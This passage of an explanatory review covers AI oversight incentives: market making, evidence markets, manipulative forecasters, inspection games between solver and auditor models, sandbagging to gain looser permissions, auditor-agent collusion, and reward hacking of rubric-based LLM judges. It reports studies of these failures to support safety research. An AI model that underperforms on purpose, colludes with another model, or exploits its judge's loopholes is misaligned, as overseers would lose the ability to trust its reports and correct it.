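Irving, one of the originators of debate, suspects that a more realistic analysis, which accounted for such obstacles, would put market making in a smaller class than R, though he describes this as an intuition that he has not formalised. He still finds the scheme interesting, but points out that the existing analysis also leaves out a practical limit, the amount of human judgment available for training. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about how market making would work with real judges.

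### Language models as predictor and trader

Nobody has yet reported training models this way. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) presents a small program in which openly available models play both roles. The program leaves out the training steps, and Holmes says it does not evaluate whether the proposal works.

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, also without training. One copy of a model gave an answer, its reasoning and a probability. Another copy, prompted to act as the trader, wrote an argument meant to shift that probability as far as possible. The exchange ended after ten judgments or once the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of one another. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the first judgment to the last, in percentage points, for each family of models.

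| Test | GPT (5 models) | Qwen3 (7 models) | Llama 3 (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 2.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | 1.2 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| ETHICS, common sense | 1.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −0.3 | 10.0 | −0.9 |

The paper reports −1.00 for the GPT family on justice, but the family's five individual results average −0.31. Some of the other family averages are largely due to a single model. Llama 70B gained 17.0 points on TruthfulQA, while the other three Llama models gained about one point on average. gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, got slightly worse on three tests and lost 3.3 points on a fourth.

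Even the larger gains are weak evidence about the incentives in Hubinger's proposal. The copy acting as predictor gave its own opinion instead of forecasting anyone else's, and neither copy received a reward. The experiment also measured gains against a single first answer. A model that reconsidered its answer up to nine times might improve as much, but the experiment did not include that control. Gho and colleagues report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate sometimes produced the larger gain over its own starting point. They assumed that both copies acted in good faith and did not test what happens when one doesn't, which is the most important case for oversight.

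### Inspecting information before buying it

In market making, the trader gives its arguments to the judge before anyone pays for them. An outside laboratory with private test results might refuse to share them on those terms. A buyer needs to see information to know what it is worth, but once she has seen it, she no longer needs to pay for it. Economists call this the buyer's inspection paradox. It leaves buyers relying on titles and summaries written by the seller.

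A language model can get around the paradox because a program can erase what the model has read. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss et al., 2024) uses this in a simulated market called the Information Bazaar. A person gives a buyer model a question and a budget. Seller models offer passages at set prices, and the buyer reads them in full before deciding which to purchase. The program then deletes the passages it didn't buy from its memory, so the final answer can draw only on purchased ones. The buyer can also use its purchases to ask follow-up questions. Sellers still have to trust whoever runs the market to delete the unpurchased passages.

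The goods were passages from 725 research papers on language models. A model wrote each question from a single passage, which Rahaman and colleagues call the gold passage, so that passage was sure to answer it. In one experiment, buyers chose among the gold passage and two alternatives for each of 30 questions, either reading the passages or seeing only the paper and section titles. The table shows how reading the passages changed the buyers' choices, in percentage points.

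| Buyer | Gold passage only | Gold passage and others | Only other passages | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | +18.3 | −13.1 | −6.7 | +3.6 |
| GPT-4 | +17.2 | +1.4 | −14.8 | −6.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | +4.8 | +3.8 | −3.5 | −6.7 |

The figures are approximate, because the four changes in each row should add up to zero but are off by as much as three points. GPT-4 and Llama 2 benefited in different ways. GPT-4 bought the gold passage, alone or with others, about 19 points more often. Llama 2 bought it only about five points more often, and mainly improved by no longer buying unnecessary passages alongside it.

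The buyer models also had weaknesses. When GPT-3.5 was offered two rewordings of the same passage at the same price, it often bought both unless its prompt made it simulate an argument between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to save money. Llama 2 tended to avoid very cheap passages, perhaps because it associated low prices with low quality. The order of the offers affected all three models' choices, but it affected GPT-4's the least.

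Inspection also improved the final answers. For the same spending, a Llama 2 buyer that could read passages tended to give better answers than one that saw only titles, especially at higher spending. Without inspection, quality stopped improving after about $50 of simulated money. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and on a sample of 50 it agreed with two people about as often as they agreed with each other. That supports using GPT-4 to compare answer quality, but does not show how often the preferred answer was correct. The results are also limited to sellers that offered ordinary passages at fixed prices and did not try to mislead the buyer.

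### Half-truths and recursive inspection

A buyer who reads a passage in full can still lack context that would change its meaning, so inspection can reward half-truths. In the earlier example from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, a claim alone raises the buyer's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, but the claim with its context raises it only to 0.2. The paper compares the gains in log score only for the case where the event occurs. The table also covers the case where it does not, and adds the view of someone who knows both facts.

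| What the seller reveals | Gain if the event occurs | Gain if it does not | Expected gain, at the buyer's new belief | Expected gain, knowing claim and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 1.39 | −0.41 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| Claim and context | 0.69 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The last column shows that a buyer who acts on the claim alone does slightly worse than one who buys nothing, as judged by someone who knows both facts.

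Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh would have the buyer go back to the market before buying the claim and ask whether it is worth buying. A second seller can then earn money by offering the context. The buyer can ask the same question about that offer, and so on down to a fixed depth. In practice, a new language model at each level would inspect the offers for the level above.

A simple version of this discards what the buyer learned at one level after it is used there. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh illustrate the mistake with a choice between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. The first sellers offer the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. A seller at the next level adds that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer uses this fact only to decide which of the first two to buy, and then forgets it, the best choice left is rice. The recursive inspection protocol keeps everything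 the buyer has purchased, so the buyer can choose boiled legumes.

They prove that this protocol gives the buyer at least as high an expected benefit, after paying for information, as any other protocol in which a decision may use only the information purchased to help with it. That rule prevents a buyer from reading an offer, declining it and acting on it anyway. The expected benefit is calculated before the buyer knows what sellers will offer. The purchases may not look best afterwards, because with hindsight the buyer would always rather have made the right choice without paying for the facts that led to it. The proof assumes a buyer that updates its probabilities perfectly, which a language model only approximates. They have built a working server for such a market but report no experiments with it.

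Repeated inspection works best when sellers already have the information. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different mechanism for training an AI system. Copies of the model add information one after another until no copy can increase its expected reward by adding more. A person then evaluates each contribution in light of all of them, and each copy's reward is how much its contribution improved the person's decision, minus the contribution's cost.

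Suppose the first copy gives only the claim from the example above and the second adds the context. When both are scored at the final probability of 0.2, the first earns −0.05 and the second earns 0.09. The first would have earned 0.04 by giving both facts, so it has a reason to give them together. In general, the first copy's best strategy is to give the most valuable information that no later copy can profitably correct or extend, and the other copies then add nothing.

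Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that the market can fail when a true claim is expensive to defend. Suppose a true claim would lead to the right decision, but a cheap objection appears to refute it, and a full answer would cost 100 units to produce. If the decision is worth only one unit, no copy will pay to answer the objection. The first copy predicts this and withholds the claim. A correct proof could fail in the same way if a doubt takes one sentence to raise and a hundred pages to resolve. They hope to prove that the loss never exceeds the cost of defending the right answer, but have not done so. Even that limit would offer little protection on difficult questions, where a defence costs most.

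### Paying traders for evidence

A market price summarises what traders believe without giving their reasons, which an overseer would usually want to check. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, modify the logarithmic scoring rule to pay for reasons as well. Traders can submit a probability, a piece of evidence, or both. As good evidence accumulates, the market reduces its liquidity, the number that scales every payment:

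payment = new liquidity × ln(new price) − old liquidity × ln(old price)

Here the price is the probability that the market gave to the outcome that turned out to be true. Suppose a trader leaves the price at 0.5 and submits evidence that lowers the liquidity from £100 to £90. The trader receives £6.93 whatever the outcome, and so can sell evidence without betting. If the price were already 0.9 and correct on average, the same evidence would earn £3.25 on average, so evidence earns most when the market is most uncertain.

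The evidence can also settle the market if nobody will ever observe an outcome. Hossain and colleagues use the question of which of several language models is best at a task. Traders submit test questions with answers, and once the market has collected a set number, it works out what share each model gets right. It then draws the winner at random, with better chances for models with higher shares. For two models, the chance that the better one wins is

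1/(1 + exp(−difference in shares/temperature))

The temperature controls how random the draw is. Randomness is useful because a trader who has bet on one model might otherwise hide the questions that it gets wrong. Suppose a trader holds 5% of all the evidence. According to the paper's first theorem, at a temperature of 0.5 she can change either model's chance of winning by at most five percentage points by hiding some of it. But if the models get 70% and 50% of the questions right, the better one then wins only 60% of the time. Reducing her influence to half a percentage point takes a temperature of 5, and the better model then wins 51% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. The paper responds that a user can ignore the draw and compare the models on the collected questions, which is reasonable if traders did submit everything.

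These theorems assume that traders may withhold evidence but never fabricate it, so something has to check what they submit. The paper rules out peer prediction because its guarantees do not hold when the people verifying the evidence are also trading on it. Instead, a language model accepts or rejects each submission by default. A trader who disagrees can stake money on a dispute, which an adjudicator with access to the whole history decides. If a successful challenge wins £50 and a failed one loses £50, a challenge is worthwhile only for a trader who thinks it has a better than even chance of succeeding.

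Stakes discourage careless complaints and give traders a reason to look for the model's mistakes. But a dispute can correct an error only if somebody notices it and has a reason to contest it. The jury experiments also suggest that a second model would often share the first model's blind spots. If the adjudicator shares them, a challenger who is right loses her stake, and others learn not to object.

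### Forecasts that change what they predict

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome. An overseer asks for forecasts to act on them, so this condition often fails. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. The table shows the forecaster's expected log score for several forecasts.

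| Forecast chance of death | Extra care? | Actual chance of death | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 20% | −1.86 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | −1.06 |
| 70% | No | 90% | −0.44 |
| 20% | No | 90% | −1.47 |

No forecast can be accurate here, because any figure above 70% leads to care and any figure of 70% or lower leads to none. Forecasting exactly 70% earns the best score, so a forecaster that maximised its score would leave the patient without care, even if it had no intent to harm them. The same problem could affect market making if the judge sees the predictor's forecast before reaching a verdict. Hubinger notes that, to avoid this, the predictor would have to forecast what the judge would believe if the forecast had no influence.

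The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each course of action. The honest answers are that 90% of patients would die without care and 20% would die with it. If the forecaster reports these, the hospital provides care and the forecaster scores −0.50 on average. If the forecaster falsely claims that 95% would die even with care, the hospital withholds care, and the forecaster scores −0.33 on average for its accurate forecast of 90%. Nobody discovers the lie, because no patient receives care. The forecaster gains by steering the hospital towards the more predictable result. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this problem when there is one forecaster and the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best.

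Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and subtract the average of the others' scores from each forecaster's score. The resulting scores always add up to zero. Two honest forecasters each expect a score of zero whatever the hospital does, so neither can gain by making the outcome more predictable.

Suppose one forecaster makes the false claim about care while the other honestly reports 20%. The hospital uses the more favourable forecast for each action and provides care. The liar loses 1.91 on average, and the other forecaster gains the same amount. If both lie, care looks useless and each scores zero, but either could gain 1.91 by reporting honestly instead. Hudson proves that with this rule honesty is an equilibrium and the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. He also proves that only zero-sum scores of this kind can achieve that result without favouring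 particular outcomes.

He tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial task with eight actions and eight outcomes. He deliberately let the networks learn from how their forecasts affected the decision. With ordinary scoring, they became more accurate about the action taken but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. One version, which compared two slightly different forecasts from the same network, reduced it faster than training that only removed the reward for manipulation.

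Language models could behave differently, especially if the forecasters are copies of one model that has a preference about the outcome. Two such copies could report the same false probabilities without lowering their scores, since each scores zero whether both reports are false or both are honest. The proofs also assume that every forecaster knows the same true probabilities. That assumption would usually not hold when an overseer uses a market to combine what different participants know, and Hudson leaves the case of unequal information to future work.

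## What gives an overseeing model a reason to check carefully?

Most of the schemes described so far reward an agent, a trader or a forecaster and assume that somebody checks the result. An auditor, meaning a judge that decides which answers to examine closely, uses computing time on each check and may lose points for a false alarm. If its reward does not make up for both, training will tend to make it stop checking.

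Economists call it moral hazard when an employer cannot see how hard a worker tries, and the usual remedy is to pay for results. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a mine where effort raises the chance of finding gold from one third to two thirds. A bonus of $100 for each find makes effort worthwhile for the worker and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. Rewarding an auditor for results, however, means rewarding it for the errors it finds, and there are fewer errors to find when the agent being checked is better.

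### The inspection game

Game theorists have studied this situation since the 1960s, first for arms-control inspections and later for tax audits. In the simplest version, the agent gains nothing from an honest answer. If it gives a false answer, it gains g if the auditor doesn't check and loses L if the auditor does. The auditor gains r for each false answer it finds and loses c for each check, and checking a false answer always reveals that it is false. The table uses g = 1, L = 4, r = 1 and c = 0.05.

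| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | Agent 0, auditor −0.05 | Agent 0, auditor 0 |
| False answer | Agent −4, auditor 0.95 | Agent 1, auditor 0 |

Neither the auditor nor the agent can settle on one choice. If the auditor always checks, the agent does best to be honest, but then checking is wasted effort and the auditor does better to stop. Once it stops, the agent does better to lie, which gives the auditor a reason to check again.

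In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomize. If the auditor checks with probability a, a false answer earns the agent (1 − a)g − aL on average. That is zero or less when a is at least g/(g + L), which is 20% here. If a share e of answers is false, a check earns the auditor er − c on average, so checking is worthwhile only when e is at least c/r, or 5%. In equilibrium, the auditor checks 20% of answers, 5% of answers are false, and four fifths of the false answers go undetected.

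The auditing rate depends on the agent's payoffs and the error rate on the auditor's, which leads to some odd results.

| Change | Answers checked | Errors | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Agent loses 9 if caught, not 4 | 10% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Auditor earns 2 per error, not 1 | 20% | 2.5% | 2% |
| A check costs 0.01, not 0.05 | 20% | 1% | 0.8% |

In equilibrium, a harsher penalty for the agent does not reduce errors, because the auditor responds by checking less. The political scientist George Tsebelis put this result in the title of a 1990 article, *Penalty has no impact on crime*. Until the auditor adjusts, however, the harsher penalty does give the agent more reason to be honest.

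By the same arithmetic, a better agent weakens the auditor's motive to check. Suppose an agent makes honest mistakes in 8% of its answers. Checking is then always worthwhile, so the auditor examines every answer and would also catch any deliberate lie. If a new version makes honest mistakes in only 2% of answers, a check loses 0.03 on average and the auditor stops. The agent can now add deliberate errors until the total reaches 5%, and 4% of all answers are undetected errors, up from none.

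One remedy is to plant known errors. If at least 5% of the answers the auditor sees contain a planted error, and the auditor cannot tell which errors are planted, checking is worth the auditor's effort even when the agent is perfectly honest. Another remedy is to fix the checking rate in advance, so that it does not depend on the auditor's motive.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this reasoning to the training of language models. They start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. They see alignment as partly a matter of choosing rewards that lead the models to settle into good behaviour.

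One model, the solver, answers a question or declines to. A second model, the auditor, flags the answer for a more reliable examination that takes more resources, or lets it pass. The rewards depend on whether the solver answered, whether it was right, whether the auditor flagged the answer, and whether the flag was justified. A reward based only on the final answer would be the same whether or not the auditor caught an error.

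Their basic model gives the same equilibrium as the inspection game, except that it adds a penalty for flagging a sound answer. In the example above, a penalty of 0.1 would raise the equilibrium error rate from 5% to about 14%, because the auditor must catch more errors to offset the penalties for its false alarms. A designer who punishes false alarms to save reviewers' time may therefore get more errors.

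Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the solver gains anything from misbehaving, an honest solver and an idle auditor are never in equilibrium, although designers would most like this outcome. The only equilibrium is mixed, and training may not settle there. They therefore propose changing the rewards during training to keep the models near the outcome the designer wants. Their argument for this relies on how slowly models adapt, and they do not prove that it works.

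They also consider solvers that make unintended errors and examinations that sometimes give the wrong verdict. A large enough reward for catches can then keep the solver always honest and the auditor always checking, because there is always something to find, though some of the finds may be sound answers wrongly marked as faulty.

The experiments used programming problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined. The auditor wrote a single test meant to expose a bug, or wrote nothing. Agarwal and colleagues ran every program against reference tests to check whether it was correct. In the main run, a controller chose one of eight reward tables for each of 80 rounds of training, favouring those that had recently produced good results. The comparison runs kept one table throughout or trained the solver alone.

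| Training | Wrong programs, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Default reward table throughout | 59.8% |
| Simple right-or-wrong reward | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

On a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the share was 56.8% with changing rewards and 84.0% with the right-or-wrong reward. The solver had mainly learned when to decline, which made it more honest about its limits but no better at programming. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer every LiveCodeBench problem, 85% of its programs failed, about the same as for the original model. Of the programs it wrote for problems it would have declined, 99% failed, so it was declining the right ones.

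It is less clear whether the controller caused the improvement. It used each of the eight tables between 8 and 11 times, about as evenly as a random schedule would, and its final estimates of their value were almost identical. Variety in the rewards may have mattered more than the controller's choices, and a run with randomly chosen tables would help separate the two effects. Agarwal and colleagues also trained each version only once.

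The run with the default reward table comes closest to showing an auditor lose its reason to check. By round 46 the auditor was silent 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left too few errors to catch. But about 60% of the solver's responses to held-out problems were still wrong at the end of the run. The reward table suggests a simpler explanation. The auditor earned 1 for catching an error but lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for a malformed test, while silence had no penalty even when the program was wrong, so silence is the safest choice for an auditor that writes poor tests, however many errors there are.

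### Answers that nobody checks

One objection is that incentives can shape only behaviour that somebody eventually checks. If the examiner saw only flagged answers, an error that the auditor let pass would not affect either model's reward. Agarwal and colleagues therefore send the examiner every flagged answer and also each unflagged answer with a fixed probability. The unflagged answers are drawn after both models have acted, so neither model can know which of them will be examined.

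Random review can deter the agent even if the auditor does nothing, because the designer sets the review rate. At a rate of 5%, the condition from the inspection game requires a loss of at least 19 times the gain from an undetected lie. Review can also penalise the auditor for errors it missed. If the penalty for a missed error that comes to light is 20, a check becomes worthwhile at an error rate of 2.5% instead of 5%. The threshold never reaches zero, because there are no missed errors to expose when the agent is honest.

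Random review works only where the examiner can recognise the error. If a false answer would also fool the examiner, reviewing it more often only rewards it more often, and good behaviour on such questions has to come from what the model learned elsewhere. Random review also suits frequent small errors better than rare disasters, because the penalty comes after the harm. Agarwal and colleagues accept that a system still needs restrictions on what the agent can do. Their experiments did not test random review, because every program had reference tests.

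### When the designer does not know the agent

To set the right penalty, a designer must know what the agent gains from lying and what it can do. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, assume the designer knows neither. The agent first reports what kind of agent it is, which in practice may mean its scores on tests before release. The designer then sets permissions or rewards that depend on the report, and the agent acts.

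Their theory relies on an asymmetry: a model can fail a test on purpose, but it can't pass one that is beyond its ability. They prove that whatever a designer can achieve with some mechanism, the designer can also achieve with one in which the model's best strategy is to report honestly and then follow its instructions. Such a mechanism has to deter dishonest reports and disobedience in combination, because a capable model might feign weakness to get loose permissions and then misuse them.

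In one example, the right action is a number between 0 and 1 that only the agent can observe, and the agent prefers a number higher than the right one by its bias, b. The designer can cap the agent's action, and the best cap for a known bias is 1 − b. Suppose a weaker model has a bias of 0.1 and a stronger one a bias of 0.4, so their ideal caps are 0.9 and 0.6, and both models are able to take actions above these caps. The stronger model would deliberately do badly on a test of ability to get the looser cap. If the two models are equally likely, the test doesn't help the designer, who can do no better than set one cap of about 0.71 for both. If the stronger model had the smaller bias, it would gain by showing its ability, and the designer could do as well as if it already knew which model it had.

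A model should therefore never get more freedom by scoring lower. But the safety policies that Bergemann and colleagues quote from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI impose stricter requirements as measured capability rises, so a model that seeks access has a reason to underperform.

Another of their examples concerns the overseer's own preferences. A weak model that cannot do the task oversees a strong one. It can see the strong model's bias, perhaps by reading that model's reasoning, but it has its own bias, here 0.1. The table gives the human's average loss, measured as the squared distance from the right action.

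| What the overseer controls | Agent has no bias | Agent has a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent may act freely | 0 | 0.090 |
| The range of permitted actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| The agent's reward | 0.010 | 0.010 |

An overseer that sets the reward replaces the agent's bias with its own. In this example, that is worthwhile only if the agent is biased more than about 12% of the time. Below about 9%, the human does better to let the overseer only approve or reject. With only that choice, the overseer still approves the biased agent because their biases point the same way, although a rejection, which imposes a fixed action of 0.5, would give the human a slightly smaller loss (0.083).

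Bergemann and colleagues also construct a set of rewards that get the agent to take the right action for the human, whatever the overseer's bias, as long as that bias is within a known limit. The overseer reports the agent's bias, and the reward cancels the reported bias. If the report is wrong, the reward sometimes leads the agent to take an extreme action, which harms the overseer more than misreporting could help it. Honest mistakes have the same effect, so an overseer that misreads the bias by 0.05 will cause an extreme action about 5% of the time.

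The proof assumes that the overseer learns the agent's bias without effort. If checking took effort, the threat of extreme actions would discourage guessing. But if nearly all agents were unbiased, an overseer could report zero bias every time and seldom be wrong, so a larger share of unbiased agents would again weaken the reason to check.

### When the overseer and the agent cooperate

The inspection game treats the auditor and the agent as opponents, but they no longer are if they share a reward, or if they are copies of one model that take turns in the two roles and act to maximize the total reward. In the original example, if the auditor lets a false answer pass, the pair's total reward is 1. If the auditor reports it, the auditor gains 1 and the agent loses 4, for a total of −3. The pair therefore does better when the auditor stays silent, and a harsher penalty for the agent widens the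 difference.

Paying the auditor more does not stop it from colluding with the agent. The pair gains more from reporting an error than from staying silent only if the auditor earns more than 5 per error. But the agent can then make errors on purpose for the auditor to find, and the pair gains more than 1 each time, so no bonus prevents both schemes. Random review by someone outside the pair can prevent both. If the auditor earns 1 per catch and loses 5 for a missed error that comes to light, hiding a lie is no longer profitable once the review rate reaches 10%, and staged errors lose money.

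Bergemann and colleagues set two agents against each other in a different way, by making each agent's reward depend on both agents' actions. The size of the agents' disagreement reveals their biases, and the rewards then correct for those biases. This works only if the biases point in opposite directions and the designer knows how they are related. Two copies with the same bias would always agree, so the designer would learn nothing. The paper leaves mechanisms that deter collusion to future work.

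An auditor from the same model family as the agent can also miss the agent's errors without colluding with it. If the auditor overlooks half of the errors because it makes the same mistakes, it has to check 40% of answers instead of 20% to deter lying, and the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile doubles from 5% to 10%. If it overlooks more than 80% of them, even checking every answer won't deter lying. The correlated errors in the jury experiments suggest that this is a realistic concern, and someone reading the record of passed answers could easily mistake the shared errors for collusion.

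Rauba and colleagues argue that a model supervising other models faces the same difficulties as a human employer. It does not see everything its subordinates have read, may not see their reasoning, and cannot easily interpret their weights. They cite simulations by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which models acted against their operators when their goals conflicted or they faced replacement. The simulations are evidence that an agent may have something to hide, but not that an overseer would help hide it. Studies by Motwani and colleagues (2024) and Mathew and colleagues (2025) are more directly relevant because they cover models that collude by concealing messages in ordinary text.

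Agarwal and colleagues' default run shows that an auditor can end up staying silent about a solver's errors without any agreement between the two models. The solver earned 0.1 for a wrong program that nobody caught and lost 1 for one that the auditor caught, while the auditor faced no penalty for staying silent. The models had separate rewards and separately trained weights, so neither was trained to benefit the other.

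For the run with changing rewards, they also paired solvers and auditors from eight different stages of training. If the two models had learned to go easy on each other, pairs from the same stage should have done worse than mixed pairs. Same-stage pairs scored 0.173 on the designer's scale, compared with 0.165 for all pairs. But every auditor came from the same run as the solvers and started as the same model, so the comparison could not detect leniency towards all solvers from that run.

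## What goes wrong when decisions rest on an AI judge's verdicts?

An AI judge will make mistakes even when it has every reason to check carefully, and the harm from those mistakes depends on how people use its verdicts. If a developer uses the verdicts as a training reward, training makes the agent more likely to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. If a developer cites them as evidence that a model is safe to release, the judge's errors bias that conclusion.

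### How selection finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose an agent writes several answers to a question and a program keeps the one a judge scores highest. The judge gives 3 out of 10 to the 79% of answers that are poor and 7 to the 20% that are good. The other 1% are bad but have some feature the judge overrates, so it gives them 10.

| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Chance it is poor | Chance it is good | Chance it is overrated |
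|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| 16 | 7.4 | 2% | 83% | 15% |
| 64 | 8.4 | 0% | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 9.8 | 0% | 8% | 92% |

The program picks an overrated answer whenever at least one appears among the n it chooses from, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Up to about 14 answers, selection mostly removes poor answers, so the results improve. Beyond that, it mostly replaces good answers with overrated ones. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would not notice the results getting worse.

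Random errors in a judge's scores do less harm than bias, because bias favours a recognisable kind of text, which an agent can learn to write. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. If there is no bias, and quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width, half of the top-scoring answer's lead over the average reflects true quality, however many answers the judge scores.

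Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because rewarding overrated answers makes them more common. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises an early result by Gao and colleagues (2023), who trained language models to score well on a reward model, a program that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Past a certain point, more training lowered the models' scores from a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for the true objective.

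### Training against a written rubric

Many developers now use a general-purpose language model as the judge and give it a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share marked in the answer's favour. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such rewards diverge from the verdicts of better judges.

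The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers but had no influence on the training. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

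| Judge | Subject | Wrong credits before training, as a share of all marks | Share of new credits that the panel rejected during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The last two columns are shares of different totals, but together they show that a judge's error rate before training is a poor guide to how accurate the reward will be. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about one medical criterion in ten at the start of training, and almost two thirds of its new credits were wrong by the end.

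The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, seems to have made the model worse, although Mahmoud and colleagues ran each combination of judge and subject only once. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving to the end. The share of wrong credits could also rise because the model had run out of real improvements to make, but that alone would not explain the decline on HealthBench.

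The judges tended to give credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a required claim without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was similar. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors come from rubric marking in general rather than from one model's weaknesses. That would make a second judge less useful as a check on the first. But GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions they used to classify the errors, and the way it describes errors may have made the two judges look more alike.

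Even accurate marking did not guarantee better answers. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the model trained on medicine with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

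The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only about 9% rewarded it for being accurate or for leaving something out, so a model could gain most by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this by changing the weights, and the verdicts without a rubric also came from models. But a general preference for long answers cannot explain the verdicts without a rubric, because the panel preferred the model that wrote shorter answers.

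### Which mistake will training find?

A judge may have many weaknesses that an agent never discovers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which weakness a model would exploit first during training. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a model judge's verdict as the only reward, and studied 14 kinds of response that some judges accept even though they contain no real answer. They defined the exposure of each kind as how often the model produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it.

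Suppose a training step contains 256 responses. If 4% of them share a flaw that the judge accepts 30% of the time, that flaw is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. If 0.3% share a different flaw that the judge accepts 90% of the time, that one is rewarded about 0.7 times. The model will probably learn to exploit the first flaw sooner, although the second is more likely to fool the judge when it appears.

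The model exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of response it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but it was the kind the judge accepted most often in only six. A more accurate judge was not always safer. One judge graded 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, and the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Another graded 93.3% correctly, and the model exploited it in one run of three.

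All the exploitation happened on hard problems. Like Ye and colleagues' method, the training compares responses within a group, here of eight. A flawed response gets a training weight of about 2.5 if it is the only one the judge accepts, but about 0.5 if it is one of six. This weakens oversight where developers most need a judge's help, on the problems that an agent usually gets wrong.

These results are better evidence of which flaw a model will exploit than of how often exploitation happens. The original model almost never produced such responses (19 out of 174,760), so Lyu and colleagues first trained it to produce them occasionally. Without this initial training, the model did not exploit its judge within 300 steps.

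An agent can also exploit a judge without any change to the agent's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an experiment in which an automatic system repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt to improve the agent's score. The judge overvalued certain keywords, so the system had the agent open every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The scores rose, although the passage added nothing to the explanations.

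In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be driven mainly by interest in how they were scored. People can also mislead judges deliberately, as *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) documents in a review of 45 studies.

### When a verdict supports a safety claim

Training a model against a judge can also make that judge's verdicts unreliable as evidence. Suppose 4% of a model's outputs are unsafe. A judge catches 80% of these and never flags a safe output, so it flags 3.2% of all outputs. The developer then trains the model to avoid flags. Afterwards, 3% of outputs are unsafe, but most are of kinds the judge misses, so it catches only 20% of them and flags 0.6% of all outputs. Based on the flags, the developer would report that unsafe outputs had fallen by about 80%, when they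 had fallen by 25%.

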